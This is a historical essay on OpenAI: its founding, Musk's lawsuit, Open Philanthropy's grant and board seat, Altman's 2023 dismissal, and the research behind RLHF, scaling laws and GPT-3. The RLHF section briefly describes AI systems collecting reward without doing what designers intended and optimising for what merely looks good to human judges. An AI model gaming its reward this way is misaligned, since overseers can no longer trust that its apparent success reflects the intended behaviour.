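Musk said in court in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk placed the conversation in 2015. Isaacson's biography dates the quarrel to Musk's birthday party in 2013.

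The quarrel did not cause the founding of OpenAI, whether it happened in 2013 or 2015. Musk's birthday is 28 June, four days after he replied "Agree on all" to Altman's proposal, so a quarrel at his 2015 party would probably have come too late to matter. A quarrel in 2013 would help explain why Musk tried to buy DeepMind, but for the next year and a half he gave warnings and paid for research without starting a laboratory. Altman proposed starting one, and had already discussed the idea with Brockman.

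Musk said in a September 2025 deposition that Page stopped being his friend because Musk had recruited Sutskever for OpenAI. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes him as saying that Google co-founders Page and Sergey Brin, along with Hassabis, did everything they could to keep Sutskever from leaving. By this account the friendship survived the insult, but the quarrel may still explain why Musk was receptive to Altman's email.

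Altman proposed the laboratory in May 2015, Musk accepted the outline in June, and the founders discussed competing with DeepMind at a dinner in July. The idea of competing therefore came before the SpaceX meeting in August, though Musk and Hoffman may have used what they heard there about DeepMind's plans to compete with it, as Sebastian Mallaby claims.

What Musk heard in August could still have affected how much he gave. OpenAI says he asked for a larger role only in the autumn, after meeting the people it was trying to hire, and in November he offered to guarantee $1 billion. Nobody has published a record of the August meeting that would settle this. But even if Musk learned nothing useful, Hassabis had good reason to feel betrayed, because Musk had already agreed to help govern DeepMind's rival when he sat on a council meant to oversee DeepMind's safety.

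### What the trial revealed about motive

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the non-profit's purpose for profit. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its unanimous verdict and dismissed the claims without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its founders' promises. According to the German broadcaster DW, Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

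The trial included little discussion of extinction. When Musk's side called the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an expert, the judge barred him from discussing catastrophe because the case concerned a breach of charitable trust. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, protested that the risk was real. The judge replied that she thought he was sincere, and that it was ironic that his client was "developing the same technology", according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*.

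Musk testified that nobody could prevent AI from "killing us all" if people who wanted to profit from it were in charge. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether xAI, the for-profit AI company Musk founded in 2023, carried the same risk, and Musk said yes. Savitt also asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that Musk's 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. Isaacson's biography of Musk says it was, but Isaacson may have heard this from Musk. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes hours of questions meant to suggest that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge.

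The cross-examination damaged Musk's credibility as a witness, but it didn't show that he had made up his fear of AI. He had warned publicly about AI in August 2014 and paid $10 million for safety research before Altman first wrote to him. The best private evidence of such fear is Brockman's notes of a call in September 2017. On the call, Sutskever suggested defining a new company's mission as "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI", and Musk agreed that the idea sounded better. "Ex risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something nearly as bad, and "friendly" was Yudkowsky's word.

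More of the record concerns the fear that one man, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, would control AI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that if it won, its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be very bad news. Two years later Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI, told him there was very little chance of a good future unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could do it. After leaving OpenAI he wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis". These messages are about who would hold power, and contain hardly any complaint that Hassabis was careless about safety.

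Altman gave the same reason in court on 12 May 2026, but applied it to Musk. He testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". By 2017 they wanted a for-profit company to raise money, and they asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. According to Altman's testimony, reported in Fortune (2026), Musk replied that perhaps it should pass to his children.

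OpenAI says Musk demanded most of the shares, the post of chief executive and a majority on the board. Musk told the jury that he expected his majority stake to shrink quickly as investors joined. Bloomberg reported that he would have appointed four of twelve directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would each have had one seat. Musk would then have had a majority of the seven seats the founders filled at first, but not of the full board, so both accounts may be right. Sutskever and Brockman rejected Musk's terms. They told him that they shared his fear that Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and that they should not build a structure that would let Musk create one.

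Most of the evidence of ambition comes from the same dispute. OpenAI says Musk wanted most of the shares because he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. He then proposed that Tesla, his car company, absorb OpenAI, and when the others refused, he left to pursue AGI at Tesla. His former partners had mixed motives too. Brockman wrote in his journal in November 2017 that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose, and that "we want him out". He also wrote that converting the non-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI responds that Brockman and Sutskever were still willing to work within a non-profit if it could raise enough money.

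In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiations. They didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, because his reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation, and how it connected to his political goals.

Musk and Altman both seem to have believed that AI might kill everyone, and Altman had written so when he had nothing obvious to gain from it. But that belief had first led Musk to pay for research and Altman to ask for regulation. To found OpenAI, they also had to distrust whoever was ahead and think they would do better themselves.

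## Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and the board seat it brought

In March 2017, while Musk was still OpenAI's largest donor, effective altruism's main funder, Open Philanthropy, announced a $30 million grant to the laboratory. The grant would be paid in equal parts over three years, and OpenAI could spend it as it chose. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its executive director at the time of the grant, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors in 2012, was now helping to fund and govern a laboratory that wanted to build AGI.

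### What Open Philanthropy wanted

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its decision to make the grant on a page that OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication. OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing general funding and a partnership. It expected the partnership to do more good than the money. Karnofsky would visit about once a week and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to argue for alignment research, close study of the policy problems advanced AI would raise, and good basic research.

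Open Philanthropy wanted close ties to a company or laboratory that was openly trying to build AI able to transform the world, was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It expected that, if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It also hoped that a leading laboratory would give safety researchers good jobs and make safety research respectable.

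These conditions required a laboratory to be making progress at the frontier, so one that refused to advance AI because it thought AI too dangerous would not have qualified. Open Philanthropy described what it could gain from being close to a leading laboratory, but not the risk that its money or name would help that laboratory advance AI faster. It may have considered this risk privately, since it said it could not easily communicate its full thinking.

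The size of the grant surprised people, as Open Philanthropy had expected. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of its grant to OpenAI. It gave Bostrom's institute at Oxford about $2 million, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017).

Open Philanthropy reported one past disagreement with OpenAI, over openness. It thought that spreading AI widely might reduce the danger, but that laboratories might instead need to keep some breakthroughs secret. Its sources included Scott Alexander's essay against open AI. OpenAI's public statements had since become more favourable to secrecy, so Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected new ones. It promised informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years to assess whether the partnership had changed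 anything OpenAI did.

The page ended by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy said that it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories largely on its technical advisers' views. That choice was easy to defend on other grounds. The personal ties are a better reason to doubt Open Philanthropy's judgement that OpenAI's leaders appeared "highly value-aligned" with it, because an outsider would have found that harder to check.

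### How much the money mattered

Open Philanthropy said only that OpenAI had "significant sources of revenue" besides the grant. By OpenAI's later figures, the grant was a little over a fifth of all donations to the non-profit. If OpenAI counted it among the gifts from donors other than Musk, it made up about a third of the money from those donors.

The grant's timing made it more useful than those shares suggest. Musk withheld money during the dispute over control in 2017 and left the board early in 2018. Two years of the grant would have paid for the larger computing cluster that Sutskever wanted in July 2017. But one year of the grant was only a fifteenth of what Brockman soon thought OpenAI might need for 2018. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more than thirty times the whole grant.

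Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant and who later invested in Anthropic, looked back at messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky about what would have happened without the grant. In comments on an effective altruism forum, he correctly put the chance that OpenAI would not have started at "effectively 0%", since it had launched more than a year before the grant. He thought it most likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, or that its other donors would have given more. He also recalled that Altman had not been pressing for money and had treated the offer as an invitation to join in.

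Moskovitz hopes that the grant slowed AI down, and is "quite skeptical" that it sped AI up. His reasoning is more convincing for the second claim. If OpenAI had become a for-profit company sooner, it might have raised large sums sooner, as he suggests, but it would have had weaker results to show investors. Frontier research is also unpredictable, and an extra $10 million a year can let a laboratory try again after an expensive experiment fails, when it might otherwise have to give up. The grant probably sped OpenAI up by a small amount, and the evidence doesn't allow a better estimate.

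### How the non-profit controlled the company

OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019 and left the non-profit's board in charge of it. Investors could earn only a limited return and did not elect the directors. The directors chose their own successors, and their duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. They could dismiss the chief executive by a majority vote without asking Microsoft, which invested another $10 billion in 2023.

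Karnofsky, who had by then married Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board in 2021, when she and her brother Dario started Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff. Staying would have made him a director of their main competitor. Two other directors had ties to effective altruism. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined in November 2018 and was also a trustee of a charity that housed several of the movement's organisations. Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, joined in September 2021. OpenAI (2021) noted in its announcement that she had advised policymakers and grant-makers while at Open Philanthropy, and Brockman praised her thinking about long-term risks.

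According to the 2017 page, Karnofsky himself would get a board seat, with no mention of a right to name his successor. Toner's appointment is often described as Open Philanthropy passing on its seat, but she probably got it through relationships the grant had built, and the other directors could have chosen somebody else.

McCauley said in a recorded deposition that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the structure because it could resist pressure from investors, but that it worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little (Robertson and Lopatto, The Verge, 2026).

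### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023 four directors removed Altman as chief executive and took him and Brockman off the board. The four were Toner, McCauley, Sutskever (still OpenAI's chief scientist) and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified in October 2025, in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but Reid Hoffman, Musk's former go-between Shivon Zilis, and the politician Will Hurd left for different reasons and were not replaced. The four votes to remove Altman were therefore a majority, which they would not have been on the nine-member board. Both Toner's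 and McCauley's votes were needed, because three votes out of six would only have been a tie.

Sutskever took his complaints to the three independent directors, who did not work at OpenAI. They asked for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email and left Altman out, because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She later testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

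The memo had serious weaknesses. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people it named as witnesses, and did not know whether anyone else on the board had. It also accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed a review by OpenAI's internal safety board. Under questioning, Sutskever said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or Altman had opposed it. He had learned nothing that changed his view of Altman, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

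Toner and McCauley had their own reasons for firing Altman. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2024), she says Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing firing him. Sutskever thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI, and had at one point told Altman that he supported removing her. Weeks later he voted with her against Altman, so the four directors who voted to fire him are unlikely to have shared a single plan. McCauley cited resistance to oversight, lies, complaints from senior staff, and "repeated crisis events" that she blamed on Altman's behaviour.

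### Was it about safety?

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to Good Morning America. They found that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal. In its March 2024 summary, OpenAI said the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. The board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", O'Brien and Hadero reported.

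OpenAI published only a summary of the report, and the new directors who commissioned the investigation had an interest in putting the episode behind them. The finding is still consistent with what Toner and McCauley have said under oath, since neither claims that the board had discovered a dangerous model. But it rests on a narrow idea of safety. A board whose main job is to judge whether a powerful technology is safe can't do that job if it doubts what the chief executive tells it. McCauley said she doubted that the directors were really overseeing the company when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Particular releases also came up at the trial, and *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* names the deployment of GPT-4 in India as one of the warning signs that led to the vote.

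People who think effective altruists staged a coup point to the directors' links to Anthropic, a rival company. In Sutskever's deposition, a lawyer for OpenAI linked Toner to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky and Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled a call that weekend in which Dario and Daniela Amodei discussed merging the two companies, with Anthropic's leaders taking charge. He said they were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very soon after they began. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner has denied arranging the call and denied that the other directors supported a merger.

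Even by Sutskever's account, the merger proposal came after the dismissal. He wanted Altman removed but did not want the merger. D'Angelo had no known stake in Anthropic. The links explain why two safety-minded people were on the board, but they are weak evidence of a plot.

### Why the board gave way

Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. Instead, more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Microsoft had announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. McCauley testified that the two men were said to be calling employees about "an evil coup". Many employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

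Shortly before Altman's dismissal, Peter Thiel warned him at a dinner in Los Angeles that staff who feared AI might turn against him. Thiel, who had funded Yudkowsky's institute and then DeepMind, told Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe that stuff", according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey. Musk's lawyer later showed the article to Sutskever.

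The letter suggests that he was wrong about where such beliefs would lead people. If half of OpenAI's staff shared Yudkowsky's fears, most of them still sided with Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that she had signed because she thought that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

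In a meeting with the board, OpenAI's executives said that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She was right in principle, because a charity meant to benefit humanity should be willing to close a laboratory that endangers humanity. Sutskever accepted that Toner's claim could be true in extreme circumstances, but thought it was definitely not true then.

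The bigger problem was that closing OpenAI would have achieved little, because its researchers would have gone to Microsoft together, and Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Researchers' loyalty had given DeepMind's founders some power against Google, but at OpenAI it protected the chief executive, Sam Altman, from the board that was supposed to oversee him. The directors also gave the staff little explanation, so employees who might have sided with them had no evidence to weigh against Altman's version.

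The board agreed to take Altman back four days after firing him. In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, Altman said the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure, according to California Insider.

### Who controls OpenAI now

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed on a three-person board with Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. When Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, joined in August 2024, OpenAI's announcement still listed Altman on the board's safety committee, which was meant to check his decisions. Altman left the committee the next month.

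In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all of its directors. These terms came out of reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and they explicitly let the Foundation's safety committee halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special Class N share would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold its whole stake.

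On paper this is stronger than what the board had in 2023, because it adds a specific power to stop a model to the general power to fire the chief executive. But Altman or his designee still decides first whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to overrule that decision. Only two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Kolter and Christiano, do not also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement. To remove Altman by a majority, those two would need the votes of four directors who do. The Foundation's shares have also made it the largest charity in the United States, worth $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that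 with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Christiano, who returned to OpenAI with his appointment in September 2026, was one of the two OpenAI researchers named in Open Philanthropy's disclosure nine years earlier. Between the disclosure and his appointment, he founded a non-profit for alignment research and evaluated models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation also gave him a place on the safety committee, and he attends the company's board meetings without a vote. He said that recent progress made the committee's job "more important and more challenging than ever".

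### Legitimacy or leverage

Karnofsky gave his fullest public judgement of the grant in January 2023, ten months before the dismissal, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In the episode, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Patel asked him about giving that might do harm and raised OpenAI as an example. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force overall. He thought it had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall record, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions.

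That defence depends on what the seat changed, and there is little public evidence of that. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space" for safety and governance and urging the other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz was not sure what else he could share for legal reasons, and said a director's influence is hard to establish anyway. Neither man named a decision that the seat had changed. Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI set up its for-profit company, took its first $1 billion from Microsoft and trained GPT-3, the large language model it released in 2020. Outsiders can't tell whether he slowed or changed any of these.

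Critics argue that the grant did its harm by improving OpenAI's reputation as a place to work among people who feared AI, and that the labour of those who went there was worth far more than $30 million. Open Philanthropy had wanted the partnership to make safety research respectable inside a leading laboratory. The partnership probably also made OpenAI more respectable to safety researchers, but the size of this effect is unclear. Amodei and Christiano were already at OpenAI, and the laboratory could attract ambitious researchers without anyone's endorsement.

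The case for the grant rests on the board's removal of Altman in November 2023, the only time that directors of any of the three companies have removed a chief executive. Two of the four votes came from Toner and McCauley, who belonged to the same circle as the grant-makers, and the motion would have failed without them. It is doubtful that the grant deserves credit for this, since Karnofsky had left the board and OpenAI had chosen Toner and McCauley itself. The safety community also lost both seats as a result, and Altman ended up more secure. When the grant bought a seat in 2017, OpenAI was a small non-profit, but by 2023 the board was trying to control a company whose staff, computers and money could all move to Microsoft within days.

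## Safety researchers and the making of GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Open Philanthropy hoped its 2017 grant would help make OpenAI a good place for safety researchers to work. Dario Amodei already led research there, and Paul Christiano started working there full-time that year under Amodei. Over the next three years, they and their colleagues found a practical way to train AI systems on human judgement, measured how much language models gain from more computing power, and built GPT-3, a language model ten times larger than any earlier one of its kind. OpenAI later combined these results in ChatGPT.

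In the earlier cases, people worried about AI mostly supplied money, introductions and ideas. At OpenAI they also did the engineering, and that work is the most direct evidence that they sped AI up. They had important help from colleagues outside the group around Amodei, including Alec Radford, who created the first GPT model, and Ilya Sutskever, an early advocate of very large models.

### Learning a backflip from human judgement

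In reinforcement learning, somebody has to write a rule for rewarding the system. That is easy for Pong, which has a score, but hard for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. If the rule is slightly wrong, the system may collect a lot of reward without doing what its designers wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) connected this difficulty with the fear that AI systems would pursue the wrong goals, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Three of the six authors, including Shane Legg, worked at DeepMind, so OpenAI was cooperating with the company its founders had set out to compete with.

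Their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), replaces the written rule with a second neural network, called a reward model, which learns to predict what people will prefer. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The AI system acts, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
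3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

For each clip, the reward model adds up the rewards it predicts, which gives a total R. It then converts the two totals into a probability that the person will prefer clip A to clip B:

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If A totals 2 and B totals 1, the probability that the person picks A is about 73%. If the person picks B anyway, training lowers A's total relative to B's. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because even a careful judge makes mistakes.

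They first tested the method on tasks that had a true score, which they hid from the system. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the system did nearly as well with 700 comparisons as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true score. The results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. On Qbert the system never got past the first level, perhaps because people found short clips of the game confusing.

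Then they tried teaching behaviour for which nobody had written a score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, land upright and start again. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time.

Other researchers had already trained simpler systems on people's ratings, so the main advance was the low cost. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the system did. The team estimated that training it on an Atari game cost about $25 for computing and $36 for human labour at the American minimum wage.

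The experiments also revealed a weakness in the reward model. In one set of tests, the researchers replaced the human judges with a program that preferred whichever clip had the higher true score. When this program compared only clips from the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. Continuing feedback throughout training could correct this.

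A more serious problem is that RLHF rewards whatever looks good to the person judging, and people cannot always tell what an action will lead to. Christiano expected simple versions of the method to run into trouble for this reason. He saw RLHF as a first step towards methods in which AI systems would help people judge other AI systems.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

Christiano wanted to apply RLHF to language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to expand. In 2018 Radford produced the first GPT, using the transformer, a neural network design Google researchers had published in 2017.

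According to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Amodei wanted to take human feedback beyond simulated robots, but the first GPT was too limited. He told her in 2019 that he wanted a model that could "have a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". So he and other safety researchers joined Radford and trained larger and larger models. The largest, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

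OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but it could write coherent paragraphs and do some translation, summarising and question answering. OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of malicious use and published a much smaller version.

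In May OpenAI began to call this a "staged release", MIT Technology Review reported. The first version had 124 million parameters, about 8% as many as the full model. By August OpenAI had published a version with 774 million and was still prepared to change its plans if it found signs of misuse. It published the full model in November, nearly nine months after the announcement. OpenAI concluded that the delay and its work with outside research partners had helped it anticipate misuse.

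OpenAI showed restraint by releasing GPT-2 in stages at a time when researchers generally published their models at once. But it had described its method in a paper in February, so a competitor with enough computers could have trained a similar model without waiting. The staged release gave people time to prepare for misuse but probably did little to slow competitors.

### The scaling laws

In January 2020 another group at OpenAI published a study of scaling, which means improving models by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who worked part-time at OpenAI, led the study with Sam McCandlish. Amodei, an old friend of Kaplan's, guided the project.

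Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models, the smallest with 768 parameters and the largest with 1.5 billion. They measured each model's loss, which shows how badly it predicts the next token. A token is a word or part of a word, and a lower loss is better. The loss fell smoothly as a power of the computing used in training:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

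Here C is the amount of computing, C₀ is a constant, and α was about 0.057 in the simplest version of the fit. Ten times the computing therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.057), or about 0.877, a cut of about 12%. That fit included some wasteful training runs, so for predictions the researchers recommended a corrected value of 0.050, which gives a cut of about 11%.

These returns diminish quickly. With α at 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing. Still, the trend was so regular that it gave companies a reason to spend more. They could train a few small models, extend the line, and estimate how well a much more expensive model would do before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the largest sizes they tested, although they knew it must flatten eventually. They also warned that smooth progress in the loss might hide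 sudden changes in what a model could do.

They then worked out how to divide a given amount of computing between model size and training text. Training takes roughly C = 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and advised using most of any increase in computing to make the model larger. With ten times the computing, the model would be about five times larger but trained on only about twice as much text.

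Two years later, a DeepMind team showed that this advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. One of their methods was to fit the loss with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

in which A, B, p and q are constants. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it sees more text. Spending nearly everything on one of them leaves the other too large.

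The earlier mistake came partly from how OpenAI's researchers had measured short training runs. Training changes a model in steps that start large and shrink towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same length and used the loss partway through as an estimate for a shorter run. But at that point a run has not yet taken its small final steps, so its loss is higher than that of a run planned to be short. Many of their models were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best balance shifted slightly at larger sizes.

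*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Under the new rule, the same amount of computing would have gone to a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. DeepMind tested its finding by building Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than GPT-3 and DeepMind's own Gopher, which had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and used the same amount of computing. The rule considers only the computing used in training, and companies now often train small models on far more text because these are cheaper to run.

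DeepMind's correction changed how companies should divide their computing between model size and training text, but it supported the larger claim that more computing would reliably produce better models. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the OpenAI paper's findings had led the field to train larger and larger models. Most of the large models of the two years after the OpenAI paper were trained on too little text for their size, so some of the money spent on them was badly spent. The mistake may also have lost the industry some of the time that the discovery had saved.

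Researchers outside OpenAI had the idea too. Kaplan and colleagues cited a 2017 study that had already found power laws in language modelling, and mentioned another, published at about the same time as theirs, that made similar predictions. Somebody else would probably have worked out the details soon. OpenAI's researchers were unusual in being willing to commit a supercomputer on the expectation that the power laws would hold.

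### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 and ten times as many as the previous largest model of its kind. Training took several thousand petaflop/s-days, compared with tens for GPT-2. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine performing a thousand trillion operations a second.

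Under the scaling law, about a hundred times more computing should lower the loss by only about a fifth. But GPT-3 could do many tasks that GPT-2 did badly. It could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, without further training. It answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with several. The last score was the highest yet for a model answering from memory, including models trained specially for the task. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference.

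Microsoft supplied the computers. Hao reports that the company was about to deliver a machine with 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and that Amodei wanted to use all of them at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Many colleagues doubted that this would work, and some argued that growing the models gradually would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever supported him. Soon afterwards, Amodei became a vice-president of research.

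Six of GPT-3's 31 authors later helped to found Anthropic. All of them except Ben Mann had also had some part in the earlier work:

| Later Anthropic founder | RLHF, 2017 | Scaling laws, 2020 | GPT-3, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-author | Guided the project | Designed and led the research |
| Tom Brown | Co-author | Helped write the model code | Built the models and ran training experiments |
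| Jared Kaplan | None | Led the research | Predicted the gains from size |
| Sam McCandlish | None | Led the research | Predicted the gains from size |
| Ben Mann | None | None | Prepared the data and ran training experiments |
| Jack Clark | Read a draft | Gave comments | Led the analysis of ethical impacts |

Christiano did not co-write the GPT-3 paper, but Brown and colleagues thanked him and Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, for early discussions about scaling. Radford and Sutskever advised the project. The acknowledgements in these papers are better evidence than later recollections, because they date from before anybody was accusing the researchers of speeding up AI.

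### "Scale first, then make it safe"

OpenAI had said that GPT-2 might be dangerous, so a stronger model could be more dangerous. According to Hao, Amodei nevertheless argued that OpenAI should scale its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately.

He expected someone else to scale up language models soon if OpenAI did not. If OpenAI got there first, it could use its lead to study the strongest models and make them safer before the public or a careless competitor had anything similar. Altman had made a similar argument for founding OpenAI, but without the promise that the laboratory would wait once it was ahead.

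Amodei also thought that safety research needed capable models, because nobody could study how to teach a machine human values in conversation if the machine could not hold a conversation. Christiano's 2017 prototype failed, but the same basic method later worked on much better language models, which supports Amodei's view.

The plan could work only if OpenAI kept its methods secret and the people who wanted to wait could decide when to release a model. Neither condition held. OpenAI published the scaling laws in January 2020, and in May it described GPT-3's size, data and training. In June it opened a commercial API, which let other companies send text to the model and use its replies in their own products.

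Amodei reportedly did not want GPT-3 to become a commercial product so quickly. Hao writes that Altman had already decided how OpenAI would release the model while letting those who disagreed believe they still had a say. The dispute was one reason Amodei and others left at the end of the year. Most of this account reflects the view of the people who left. OpenAI could fairly answer that offering a model through an interface is safer than publishing it, because the company can see how customers use it and cut them off.

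Even so, Amodei had no good reason to count on a long delay. OpenAI already had a for-profit company and depended on Microsoft's money and computers. The scaling work he helped with had also made the model so much better than its competitors that selling it was an obvious next step, which made the plan to wait harder to carry out.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

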